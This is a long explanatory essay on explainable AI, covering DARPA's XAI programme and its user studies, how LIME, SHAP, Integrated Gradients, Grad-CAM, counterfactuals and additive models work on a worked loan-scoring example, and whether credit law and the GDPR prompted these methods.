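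DARPA wanted the interface to be a dialogue in which users could ask for more detail. It expected each team to combine machine learning researchers with specialists in how people use computers, and to cost between $800,000 and $2 million a year. A separate psychology team would summarise theories of how people explain things to each other, then turn them into a computational model that predicted how effective an explanation would be. Developers could have used a working model to discard bad explanations without recruiting volunteers to test each one.

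### Five measures of an explanation

Gunning's briefing also listed five measures for judging the results. The last column below applies them to the reviewer with 100 loan files.

| Measure | What it covers | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Ratings of how clear and useful the explanation is | The reviewer says the explanations are clear |
| Mental model | Whether the user understands the system and can predict what it will do | She can tell in advance which applications the model will refuse |
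| Task performance | Whether the explanation improves the user's decisions | She gets more than 80 files right |
| Trust assessment | Whether the user trusts and uses the system appropriately | She overrides it mainly in the files it gets wrong |
| Correctability | Whether the user can find and fix errors | She notices that it has read a monthly income as a yearly one |

DARPA treated correctability as "extra credit" because most machine learning of the time gave users no way to correct a model. A system could score well on satisfaction and badly on every other measure. No measure tested faithfulness directly, although users who believe a false explanation should make worse predictions.

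*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the planned experiments. Some participants would use a system with full explanations, some with partial explanations, and some with none. Others would use a leading system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the same system with and without explanations would isolate their effect, and comparing it with the leading system would show whether the explainable model was less accurate. The plan did not include a group who saw only a confidence score or a record of past accuracy, so it could not show whether explanations were better than these simpler aids.

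### Why the target was appropriate trust

Gunning and Aha define appropriate trust as the user's ability to know when to trust a system's recommendations and when not to. Raising trust in general would have been an easier goal, but it would not have helped the analyst or the operator. Suppose 30 of an analyst's 100 alerts are false. An explanation that makes all 100 more convincing will lead her to waste time investigating the 30 false ones. A good explanation would make her more confident about the 70 real alerts and less confident about the rest, and her average level of trust might hardly change.

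The operator likewise needs to learn which missions a drone should not be used for. If the drone is bad at everything, a successful explanation leads him to stop trusting it. The psychology team's diagram of the process allowed for this by showing that an explanation may first produce either trust or mistrust, with appropriate trust coming later. Lee and See had also made appropriate trust the goal for automation in 2004.

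### What the programme delivered

Eleven development teams started work in May 2017. Five worked on the analyst's problem, three on the operator's and three on both. The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the work, and the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition led the psychology team. By the end, about 12,700 people had taken part in user studies. Around 10,800 of them did the experiments on their own, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900.

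DARPA had planned to test all the systems on common problems in the second phase, but the managers decided it would be more valuable to try many approaches on many kinds of task. The evaluators instead scored how well each team had designed its user studies. The change probably led to better experiments and more variety. But each team chose its own task, users and explanations, so we can't tell from the results which of the three strategies works best.

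The computational theory of explanation proved too ambitious. The psychology team produced descriptive models, which set out the steps from explanation to trust and what to measure at each step. The models helped the other teams design their studies. But they cannot predict whether a new kind of explanation will work, so developers still have to test it on people. The managers concluded in 2021 that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations.

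### Does explanation cost accuracy?

The call assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Deep learning was often the most accurate method and the hardest to explain, and decision trees were the reverse. Gunning's briefing illustrated this with a chart that placed neural networks near one end and decision trees near the other. He marked the explainability scale "notional", so the chart showed a general impression rather than measurements.

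There was already evidence that accuracy and readability do not always conflict. A year earlier, Caruana and colleagues had published a readable pneumonia model that was as accurate as more complex ones. Cynthia Rudin, who co-invented the rule lists that DARPA cited as a promising interpretable model, later argued that the conflict is often a myth.

By 2021 the managers had also found cases in which explanation improved performance. Developers normally train a model only to reduce the errors in its answers. If they train it to give explanations as well, they can reduce a combined error, which in a simple version is

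L = L(answer) + λ L(explanation)

Here λ sets how much the explanations count. A bird model that has to mention a red crown must learn to detect one, and may then rely less on the background. The managers warned that this may not always happen. Even when it does, the extra accuracy does not show that the explanations are faithful, because a model can learn to detect red crowns, mention them in its explanations and still identify the bird from something else.

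### An agent that had learned its lines

Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company, led one of the teams. It began with Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves along the lines of a board, collecting points and avoiding enemies. The team trained an agent (a program that chooses its own moves) that appeared to dodge enemies cleverly. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team tried to explain individual moves. They hoped for explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would have gone straight on if the enemy had not been there", but the agent did not react consistently when they changed the situation.

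Druce and colleagues spent a long time looking for a bug in their explanation software before they suspected the agent. When they removed enemies or moved the player to another part of the board, the agent's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations, and they called its actions "fundamentally unexplainable". They compared it to an actor who leaves the room because the script says to and has no idea what he would do in a different play. Trying to explain the agent had uncovered a serious fault that wasn't visible in its scores, although it took tests on altered games to confirm it.

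#### A study with 18 people

The company then tried to show users when the agent was reliable, instead of explaining its moves. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an interface that plotted two numbers as a game went on:

- Value estimate error = Σ |Q(sₜ, *a*) − V(sₜ)|. Q is the future reward that the agent predicted at each step and V is the reward it actually went on to get, so a high total means that it misjudged its situation.
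- Distance to the nearest training sample = min ‖F(s*) − F(s)‖². F is the network's internal representation of a game state, s is the current state and s* is any state from training. A large distance means that the situation is unfamiliar to the agent.

The interface also explained the graph in words and showed how the agent would score if someone changed the board. In Lee and See's terms, most of this information is about performance rather than process.

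Eighteen people took part, some with this interface and some with a plain one. They watched three agents play, then filled in questionnaires with a scale from 1 to 5. Finally, they looked at 36 still images and predicted how well each agent would do.

| | With explanations | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.32 | 2.60 | 0.058 |
| Acceptance | 4.02 | 2.67 | 0.03 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. In their summary, Druce and colleagues claim a statistically significant increase in both trust and acceptance, but only acceptance had a p-value below 0.05. Participants with explanations were only slightly better at predicting what the agents would do, and Druce and colleagues acknowledge that these participants may not have understood the agents much better.

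The acceptance result is also weaker than it looks. The questions were about whether the interface helped people understand how the agent would perform, which the plain interface was not meant to do. All the questions were worded positively. The group with explanations trained for about 15 minutes, while the other group trained for less than five. The error measure used the rewards from the rest of the game, which an operator would not have during a real mission. Most importantly, the agents were fragile, so under DARPA's own definition it is not clear that trust in them should have risen.

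#### Larger and better tests

Alan Fern and Margaret Burnett of Oregon State University, who belonged to another DARPA team, worked on a larger experiment. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes how 124 people without AI training watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw heat maps of what influenced the agent, another saw bars that divided its predicted score into types such as damage to enemy forts, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. The bars add up to the total predicted score, much as the points in a credit scorecard add up to the credit score.

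Only the group with both explanations described the agent's method significantly better than the group with neither. People's success at predicting its next move varied a lot between situations, with no sign that any group improved over time. However, eight people noticed that the agent greatly overestimated the risk of harming its own side, and all eight had seen the bars. Finding such a fault may be more useful to a developer looking for errors than a higher average score.

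Charles River Analytics came closer to testing appropriate reliance in its last study, which used the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Players could let an AI helper control some of their soldiers or keep control of them all. The researchers made the helper fail in about a third of the rounds, for example whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. After seeing explanations, players made better choices about when to use the helper and scored higher. Some positioned their own soldiers to draw enemies out of the area that triggered the fault. Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement before the explanations.

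This is good evidence that explanations can do what DARPA wanted, but the conditions were favourable. Researchers walked the players through the explanations and had them read some aloud. Even so, some players rejected correct explanations because no human would fail that way. Each fault also followed a rule that could be stated in one sentence, whereas the Amidar agent's memorised moves followed no such rule.

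## How do the main methods try to show when a system deserves reliance?

While DARPA was planning and starting its programme, researchers published several methods that developers can apply to many kinds of model. Some of these researchers gave much the same reason for their work as DARPA, that people need a way to tell when to trust a system. Most of the methods explain a single output of a finished model. With additive models, people can instead read the model itself.

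The methods are easiest to compare on a case small enough to check by hand. Suppose a bank scores applicants by subtracting twice their debt from their income, both in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 40 − 2 × 15 = 10, so the bank refuses her. The average applicant has an income of 45 and a debt of 8, and scores 29.

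This model is simple enough to understand without an explanation method, but applying the methods to it shows exactly what each one computes. The model is linear, so an extra £1,000 of debt lowers any applicant's score by the same number of points. Most complex models are not linear, so the methods have to approximate or average, which can make their results differ.

The post hoc methods all work from the model's scores. Their formulas do not include whether the applicant would have repaid, so they can explain a foolish refusal just as well as a sensible one.

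### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, began with a practical worry: people who do not trust a model or a prediction will not use it. They distinguished between trusting one prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), deals with single predictions. It needs to run the model but not to see inside it:

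1. Make many altered copies of the applicant and run the bank's model on each. An income of 41 with a debt of 15 scores 11, and an income of 40 with a debt of 16 scores 8.
2. Give each copy an importance that shrinks with its distance from the real applicant.
3. Fit a simple model to these scores, so that it is most accurate for the closest copies. The weights in the simple model are the explanation.

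In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the bank's model and each z is an altered copy. The importance π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) falls from 1 towards 0 as the copy's distance D from the applicant grows, and σ sets how quickly it falls. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which in practice limits how many inputs g may use.

For our applicant, LIME recovers the bank's weights, 1 for income and −2 for debt, because a weighted sum fits a linear model perfectly. The reviewer can infer that £1,000 more debt would lower the applicant's score twice as much as £1,000 less income. The weights alone do not show whether her income or her debt contributed more to her refusal, since that also depends on the amounts.

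If the bank instead deducted 2 points for each £1,000 of debt up to £16,000 and 6 points for each £1,000 above that, the weight LIME reports would depend on σ. With a small σ, nearly all the important copies have debts below £16,000, and LIME still reports about −2. With a large σ, it reports something between −2 and −6. Each weight is reasonable for some range of debts, but a reviewer who sees only the weight can't tell which range it describes. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted that some models are too irregular for any simple model to describe faithfully, even close to one case, and suggested telling users how good the fit is.

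LIME also chooses its copies at random, so two runs on a complex model can give the same applicant different weights. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) gave LIME 1 out of 5 for stability and SHAP 4. These scores are the researchers' judgements based on the literature, not measurements.

#### Huskies, wolves and snow

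For text, LIME removes words instead of changing numbers, and for photographs it greys out patches of the image. The explanation consists of the words or patches that contributed most to the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a bad image classifier to test whether such explanations would help people notice the fault. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

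The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were right. The two errors were a husky in snow labeled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labeled as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

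| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Trust fell, which was right because the classifier did not deserve any. Explanations that only made its answers more convincing would have raised trust. The experiment therefore shows that explanations can expose a fault and that people can react to it sensibly.

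But the conditions were very favorable, because the classifier had one large fault, the explanations made it visible, and everyone knows that snow in a photograph doesn't make the animal a wolf. No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change. Without a good classifier for comparison, we also can't tell whether the explanations made the students better judges or only more suspicious. The students also judged the classifier as a whole, whereas the loan reviewer has to decide which of its individual answers to accept.

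#### Choosing between two models

A reviewer has no time to read an explanation of every past decision before trusting a model. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure called SP-LIME, which picks a few cases whose explanations together cover as many of the important inputs as possible. It picks them one at a time, always choosing the case that most increases this coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier that sorts online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier correctly sorted 94.0 per cent of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The classifier correctly sorted only 57.3 per cent of web pages about the two subjects. Ribeiro and colleagues then trained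 a second version without many of the misleading words. It did worse on the test posts (88.6 per cent) but better on the web pages (69.0 per cent), so anyone who compared only the test results would have chosen the wrong version.

Groups of 100 people without expertise in machine learning then compared explanations from the two versions. They were good at picking the one that worked better on web pages, and did best when SP-LIME had chosen the examples. This is stronger evidence than the husky experiment, because one model was better than the other and the worse one scored higher on the usual accuracy test. But the experiment tested whether explanations help people choose a model, which a bank does once, and not whether they help people judge each output.

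### SHAP: sharing out the difference from the average

Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that correctly interpreting a model's output "engenders appropriate user trust". Their user studies compared the explanations with human intuition but did not test whether people relied on models more appropriately.

Their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), borrows a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide a joint profit fairly among the players who earned it. In SHAP the players are the inputs, and they share the gap between the applicant's score and the average, which is 10 − 29 = −19:

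1. Start from the average score of 29.
2. Replace the average income with the applicant's. The score becomes 40 − 2 × 8 = 24, so income contributes −5.
3. Replace the average debt with hers. The score falls to 10, so debt contributes −14.
4. Repeat this in every possible order and average the results. With debt first, the score goes from 29 to 15 and then to 10, which again gives −14 for debt and −5 for income.

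The reviewer can infer that her debt accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between her and the average applicant.

The order in which we replace inputs matters when they interact. Our applicant would score 0 if the bank took another 10 points off anyone with both an income below 42 and a debt above 10. We still compare her with one average applicant to keep the arithmetic short. If we replace the average income with hers first, income contributes −5 and debt −24. If we replace debt first, debt contributes −14 and income −15. SHAP averages the two orders and reports −10 for income and −19 for debt. These add up correctly, but the reviewer cannot see from them that each includes half of a penalty that neither her income nor her debt would have triggered alone.

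With M inputs, the contribution of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, including the empty one. v(S) is the average score when we know only the inputs in S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only this way of dividing up a score has three properties at once. The contributions add up to the score, a missing input is assigned zero, and an input's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input matters more. LIME's explanations are also additive, but its usual settings can violate the first or third property. These guarantees leave at least two choices open, and both can change the explanation a reviewer reads.

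The first choice is whom to compare the applicant with. Someone with an income of 30 and a debt of 5 would just pass with a score of 20. Compared with that person, our applicant gets +10 for income and −20 for debt, so her income now counts in her favour. American lenders face the same choice when they work out the reasons for a refusal under Regulation B. For a score that simply adds up points, the lenders' subtraction and SHAP give the same result if they use the same average.

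The contributions also depend on the values the method fills in for inputs it leaves out. Step 2 used the average debt of 8 for someone with an income of 40. If people with that income typically owe 7, and people who owe 15 typically earn 50, using these typical values instead changes the contributions to −6.5 for income and −12.5 for debt, although the model is the same. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in this second way, but they often simplify the calculation by treating the inputs as independent.

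Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because each extra input doubles the number of sets, and thirty inputs give more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the contributions from a sample of these sets. It uses a regression like LIME's, but with a different rule for how much each altered copy counts.

### Integrated Gradients: adding up small changes

A gradient measures how quickly a model's output changes when an input changes slightly. Software already calculates gradients when it trains a neural network, so a developer can get one for each pixel of a photograph with little computation and display them as a map. But gradients can miss an important input. For example, an output might rise from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stay at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient is 0, even though that input is the only reason the output isn't 0.

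Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by adding up the gradients on the way from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network, and α moves from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. Usually, 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral to within 5 per cent. As with SHAP, the contributions add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the actual input and the baseline.

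In the loan model, the gradients are 1 for income and −2 for debt everywhere. With the average applicant as the baseline, Integrated Gradients therefore gives −5 and −14 again. With a baseline of no income and no debt, it gives +40 and −30. Both pairs are correct, but a reviewer who does not know the baseline could easily misread them. For images, a black baseline gives every black pixel exactly zero, however much the network relies on that pixel, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero.

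Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to help developers understand and improve networks and help users judge them. They suggested that eye specialists could use their method to build trust in a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs. In their example, the map highlighted a few pixels that seemed to be lesions. A specialist could infer that the network had responded to relevant parts of the eye, but not that its grade was correct. The researchers offered this as an illustration and did not test the maps with specialists.

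The examples for developers are more convincing. In a network that analysed molecules, several atoms got identical contributions although they had different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design. Another network, which sorted questions by the kind of answer they needed, had learned to treat the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

With every practical test that Sundararajan and colleagues considered, they could not tell whether a map looked wrong because of the network or because of the explanation method. They therefore chose their method by listing properties it should have. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness, and they give new sets of properties that do single the method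 out.

Reasonable rules for dividing credit among a model's inputs can give different answers. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline for both is 0. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while Shapley's rule gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

### Grad-CAM: where the evidence is in a picture

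In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) argued that the purpose of explanation changes as AI improves. While a system is weaker than people, explanations help researchers find its faults. When it is about as good as people, explanations should help users trust it appropriately. Once it is better than people, explanations could teach them to make better decisions.

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, a common type of neural network for images. A late layer of such a network contains feature maps, small grids that record where in the picture the network detected particular patterns. Grad-CAM first calculates how much each pattern matters to the score for a category such as "dog", and then adds up the maps:

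αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Here y is the score for "dog", Aᵏ is the feature map for pattern *k*, and Z is the number of cells in that map. The weight αₖ is how much strengthening the pattern changes the score, on average. ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, so the heat map shows only evidence in favour of the category. The heat map is coarse, at 14 by 14 cells in two well-known networks.

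Our applicant's income and debt have no position in a picture, so Grad-CAM cannot explain her score. But the bank might also use an image network to check her scanned payslip for forgery. If the network flags the payslip and Grad-CAM's heat map covers the salary figure, the reviewer knows where to look, though not what is wrong with the figure. If the map covers a coffee stain instead, the reviewer has a good reason to doubt the flag.

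Selvaraju and colleagues asked 54 online workers to compare two networks, one more accurate than the other. The workers saw a map from each network, only for cases that both networks got right, and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2. The more accurate network received an average rating of 1.00 with an older type of map and 1.27 with a version of Grad-CAM. People could therefore identify the better network from the maps, though the older maps already helped a lot. The study did not test whether maps help people catch a network's mistakes, because it included only correct answers from the networks.

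Grad-CAM also helped the researchers repair a network that classified people in images as doctors or nurses. The maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added more female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on new images rose from 82 to 90 per cent.

In another test, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so slightly that people would not notice, and the network assigned a probability of more than 99.99 per cent to "airliner". The Grad-CAM map for "dog" still highlighted the dog, which they saw as a sign that the method is robust. The result also warns users that a sensible map does not prove the network's answer is correct, because the map can highlight evidence for a category that the network has rejected.

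### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wrote *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) with the GDPR in mind. Wachter and Mittelstadt had recently argued that the regulation contained no binding right to an explanation of a decision. The new paper proposed that companies should give people counterfactuals anyway, for approvals as well as refusals, and even when a human had helped make the decision. These explanations were meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time. Companies would also find counterfactuals easier to accept, since they would not have to disclose how a model works.

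Our applicant could receive either of two statements: the bank would have approved her with a debt of £10,000, or with an income of £50,000. A computer finds such statements by searching for an altered applicant x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The target score y′ is 20. The first part penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the real applicant x. The computer starts from random values, adjusts them, and raises λ until the score is close enough to 20. Different starting points can produce different counterfactuals. This is partly why Sovrano and colleagues gave DiCE, a widely used counterfactual tool, their lowest mark for stability.

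For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggested

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much an input typically varies between people. Explanations found with this formula tend to be short because they change only a few inputs. The formula also affects which advice the applicant gets. Cutting her debt by £5,000 is a smaller change in pounds than raising her income by £10,000. But if the MAD is £4,000 for debt and £15,000 for income, the distances are 1.25 and about 0.67, so the computer recommends a higher income. She may find it much easier to pay off £5,000 than to get a £10,000 raise. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommended giving people several counterfactuals.

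One experiment showed how badly a poor distance measure can work. A small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With an ordinary distance measure, some students would have needed impossible earlier grades, such as −1.6 or 8.4, to get an average prediction. With the MAD formula, the results were plausible. For example, a black student with an exam score of 28 would have got an average prediction if the student had scored 33.5 and been white.

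That counterfactual is evidence that race affected the student's prediction. But the same network's counterfactuals for white students did not mention race. So a counterfactual that includes race is a warning of possible discrimination, but one that omits it does not rule out that race affected the prediction.

Counterfactuals describe the model and do not predict what will happen if someone follows the advice. If our applicant changes jobs to earn £50,000, a real model might deduct points for her short time with the new employer. The bank might also replace the model before she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues suggested that companies could agree by contract to honour a counterfactual for a set period, which would make the advice much more useful.

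The method works better for forms than for photographs. The smallest change to a photograph that alters the answer is often invisible, like the one that caused the dog and cat to be labeled an airliner. A list of tiny changes to a few hundred pixels doesn't help anyone understand the answer.

### Additive models: reading the calculation itself

Caruana and colleagues chose an additive model for pneumonia so that doctors could check and edit it. The loan score is additive too:

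score = 29 + (income − 45) − 2 × (debt − 8)

For our applicant, the two terms are −5 and −14. SHAP gave the same numbers, but here they are steps in the bank's own calculation.

An additive model can use curves as well as straight lines. Its curve for debt could fall gently up to £16,000 and steeply after that, and the reviewer would see the bend that LIME might blur. The extra 10-point penalty for low income combined with high debt would need a separate term for the pair, which the reviewer could see as a patch on a heat map, whereas SHAP splits the penalty between the two inputs. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model had 46 inputs and added only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so doctors had 56 graphs to check.

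*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes software that trains such models with modern methods. The software makes a very small adjustment to one input's curve at a time and cycles through all the inputs many times so that their order does not matter. After training, each curve works as a lookup table. For an income of 40 and a debt of 15, the software looks up the points for each and adds them. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, instead trained a small neural network for each input and reached accuracy similar to that of earlier additive models.

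Banks may not have to give up much accuracy to use a model of this kind. Nori and colleagues compared theirs with LightGBM and XGBoost, two popular methods that produce more complex models. Their model predicted who had a high income with an AUC of 0.928, the same as LightGBM and slightly above XGBoost (0.922). It detected credit fraud with an AUC of 0.975, slightly below XGBoost (0.981) and even logistic regression (0.979). All the methods used their default settings, so small differences mean little.

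A much broader review, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), examined 143 papers covering 430 tabular datasets and also found that neither type of model consistently performed better. A bank that claims to need a neural network for its loan scores should therefore have to show that an additive model is less accurate on its own data.

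Images and long texts are different, because the meaning of a pixel or a word depends on those around it. Even an additive model becomes unreadable if it has thousands of terms.

### Which method suits which decision

The table rates the methods for three tasks: the reviewer's decision about one output, the bank's decision about the whole model, and the applicant's attempt to contest the result.

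| Method | One output | The whole model | Contesting a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Useful for spotting an odd reason | Useful with well-chosen examples | Limited, since the weights can vary between runs |
| SHAP | Useful for finding what sets a case apart | Useful when combined over many cases | Useful for finding which facts counted against a person |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM | Useful for checking where the evidence is | Useful for finding a bad cue that recurs | Limited, since a map gives no reason in words |
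| Counterfactuals | Useful for seeing how close a case is to the cut-off | Poor | Best for wrong facts and next steps |
| Additive models | Exact contributions | Best, since every curve is visible | Good if the operator discloses the curves |

For a single output, the methods are most helpful when something has gone visibly wrong. If someone had entered the applicant's monthly pay of about 3.3 instead of her yearly 40, SHAP would give income a contribution of about −42 instead of −5, and the reviewer would probably check her payslip. The reviewer could spot this error by reading a form with two inputs, but when there are 200, it helps to know which one to check first. If the contributions look normal, though, they do not show how likely the model is to be wrong.

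An additive model makes it easier to check the whole model, because the bank can inspect how it treats every level of debt, including levels that no applicant has had yet. The other methods depend on which cases someone chooses to explain, so they can miss a fault that affects only a few self-employed applicants. The bank still needs to test any model on new data, because a curve that looks sensible can be wrong.

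To contest the refusal, the applicant needs a reason she can check. If her debt was really £10,000, the counterfactual shows that correcting this figure alone would change the result. If the figure is right but she thinks the bank penalises debt too heavily, she needs the contributions or, better, the whole curve. In either case, she depends on the bank to choose the method, the comparison and the baseline.

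## Did concern and regulation cause the methods, or only justify them?

By early 2010, two groups of researchers had published ways to explain individual outputs of black-box models. The EU adopted the GDPR six years later, so it cannot have prompted them. But most of the best-known methods came after those two, and American credit law is older than any of them. Researchers may have been meeting a demand created by regulation, or one created by defence agencies and public alarm about opaque systems. Or they may have built the methods to debug models and study data, and cited trust and the law afterwards to justify the work. The last account fits the general-purpose methods best, although some of their inventors cared about trust from the start. The case that regulation was the cause is much stronger for counterfactual explanations and for the reasons lenders give for credit scores.

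### What the order of events rules out

| Date | Explanation methods | Law and defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | | US Congress gives refused borrowers a right to reasons |
| 2009–2010 | Explanations of single predictions from gradients and from Shapley values | |
| January 2012 | | European Commission proposes the GDPR |
| November–December 2013 | Visual explanations of image networks, including saliency maps | |
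| February 2016 | LIME | |
| April 2016 | | EU adopts the GDPR |
| August 2016 | | DARPA calls for proposals |
| 2017 | Integrated Gradients, SHAP, counterfactual explanations | DARPA's teams start work |
| May 2018 | | GDPR begins to apply |

LIME appeared six months before DARPA's call, so it was not a response to that call. The methods of 2009 and 2010 came before the European Commission proposed the GDPR.

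The law could still have had a looser influence, because people knew about it long before it took effect. Legislators debated the GDPR for more than four years, and the version that the European Parliament approved in March 2014 already mentioned an explanation of the decision. Someone working on LIME in 2015 could have expected the duty. DARPA was planning its programme that year and may have discussed it with researchers. For methods published after April 2016, the dates are consistent with every account. SHAP, for example, came after both the GDPR and LIME. To choose between the accounts, we need to know what the inventors wanted and who funded them.

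### What the inventors wanted

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) was motivated by drug discovery. Chemists often alter a promising compound to improve it, and a model that predicts whether the compound will cause mutations is more useful if it also shows which part of the molecule is responsible. The method uses the gradient of the predicted probability at a single data point. Baehrens and colleagues also tried it on measurements of 150 iris flowers. Their model classified two species as not *Iris versicolor* for opposite reasons, because one had smaller petals than *versicolor* and the other had larger ones. A global ranking of the inputs would not have shown this difference.

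Štrumbelj and Kononenko submitted *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010) in June 2009. They divided a prediction among its inputs by Shapley's rule and used sampling to keep the calculation manageable.

Computer vision researchers wanted to know what their networks had learned. Convolutional networks had recently started winning image recognition contests, and few people understood why they worked so well. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus complained that without such understanding, developers could improve the networks only by "trial-and-error". They covered parts of a picture to see which ones affected the network's answer. A month later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced saliency maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). These maps use gradients to show how much each pixel affects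 the score for a category. They also used the maps to locate objects in photographs and entered the results in a contest. Their paper does not discuss whether users should trust a network.

Trust was an early concern in the literature, however. Ribeiro and colleagues put the word in the title of the LIME paper months before ProPublica's story about COMPAS and DARPA's call. But much of what they offered was help with debugging. One of their examples is a medical model that seems accurate because patients' ID numbers happen to correlate with the diagnosis. An explanation would list the ID number as a reason, and a developer would know to remove it. In one experiment, online workers with no training in machine learning read explanations and marked irrelevant words for deletion. Each worker took 3.6 minutes per round on average, and after three rounds, each with new workers, the retrained classifiers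 did much better on new web pages.

SHAP grew directly out of earlier methods, and the researchers involved were mostly responding to each other's work. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a short forerunner of SHAP, extends the Shapley-based method of Štrumbelj and colleagues. By 2017 there were at least six related methods, and Lundberg and Lee wanted to know how they were connected and when to prefer each one. They thanked Ribeiro and Štrumbelj for their feedback, and Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier thanked Lundberg for his.

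Neither the LIME paper nor the SHAP paper mentions a law in its introduction. Introductions are imperfect evidence of motive, since researchers write them partly to persuade reviewers that a problem matters. But the omission is stronger evidence against a legal motive in SHAP's case, because Goodman and Flaxman had told computer scientists about a European "right to explanation" a year earlier, and citing it would have been an easy way to make the work look urgent.

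Counterfactual explanations, by contrast, came out of a dispute about the law. Wachter and colleagues put the GDPR in their paper's subtitle and examined how far the regulation supported each purpose they wanted explanations to serve. They wrote that machine learning researchers had been "primarily concerned with debugging" and with helping programmers see which inputs mattered, whereas their own proposal was for the people affected by decisions. They also argued that the GDPR did not oblige companies to explain individual decisions, so they were not responding to a clear legal duty.

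Even here, the law did not produce the basic idea. In 2014, David Martens and Foster Provost published a method that finds a small set of words whose removal changes how a model classifies a document. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that early rule-based systems had given closely related explanations. Their contribution was to adapt the idea to decisions about people and to defend it as a kind of explanation companies could offer without revealing how a model works.

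### Credit law as a direct cause

The clearest case of regulation prompting technical work comes from the United States and predates the GDPR. Trinkle and Baldwin (2007) wrote that lenders were not using neural networks because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act required reasons for refusing credit, and these were hard to get from the networks. They tested whether people could interpret the networks well enough to explain refusals, and concluded that lenders could use the networks for credit scoring "with caution".

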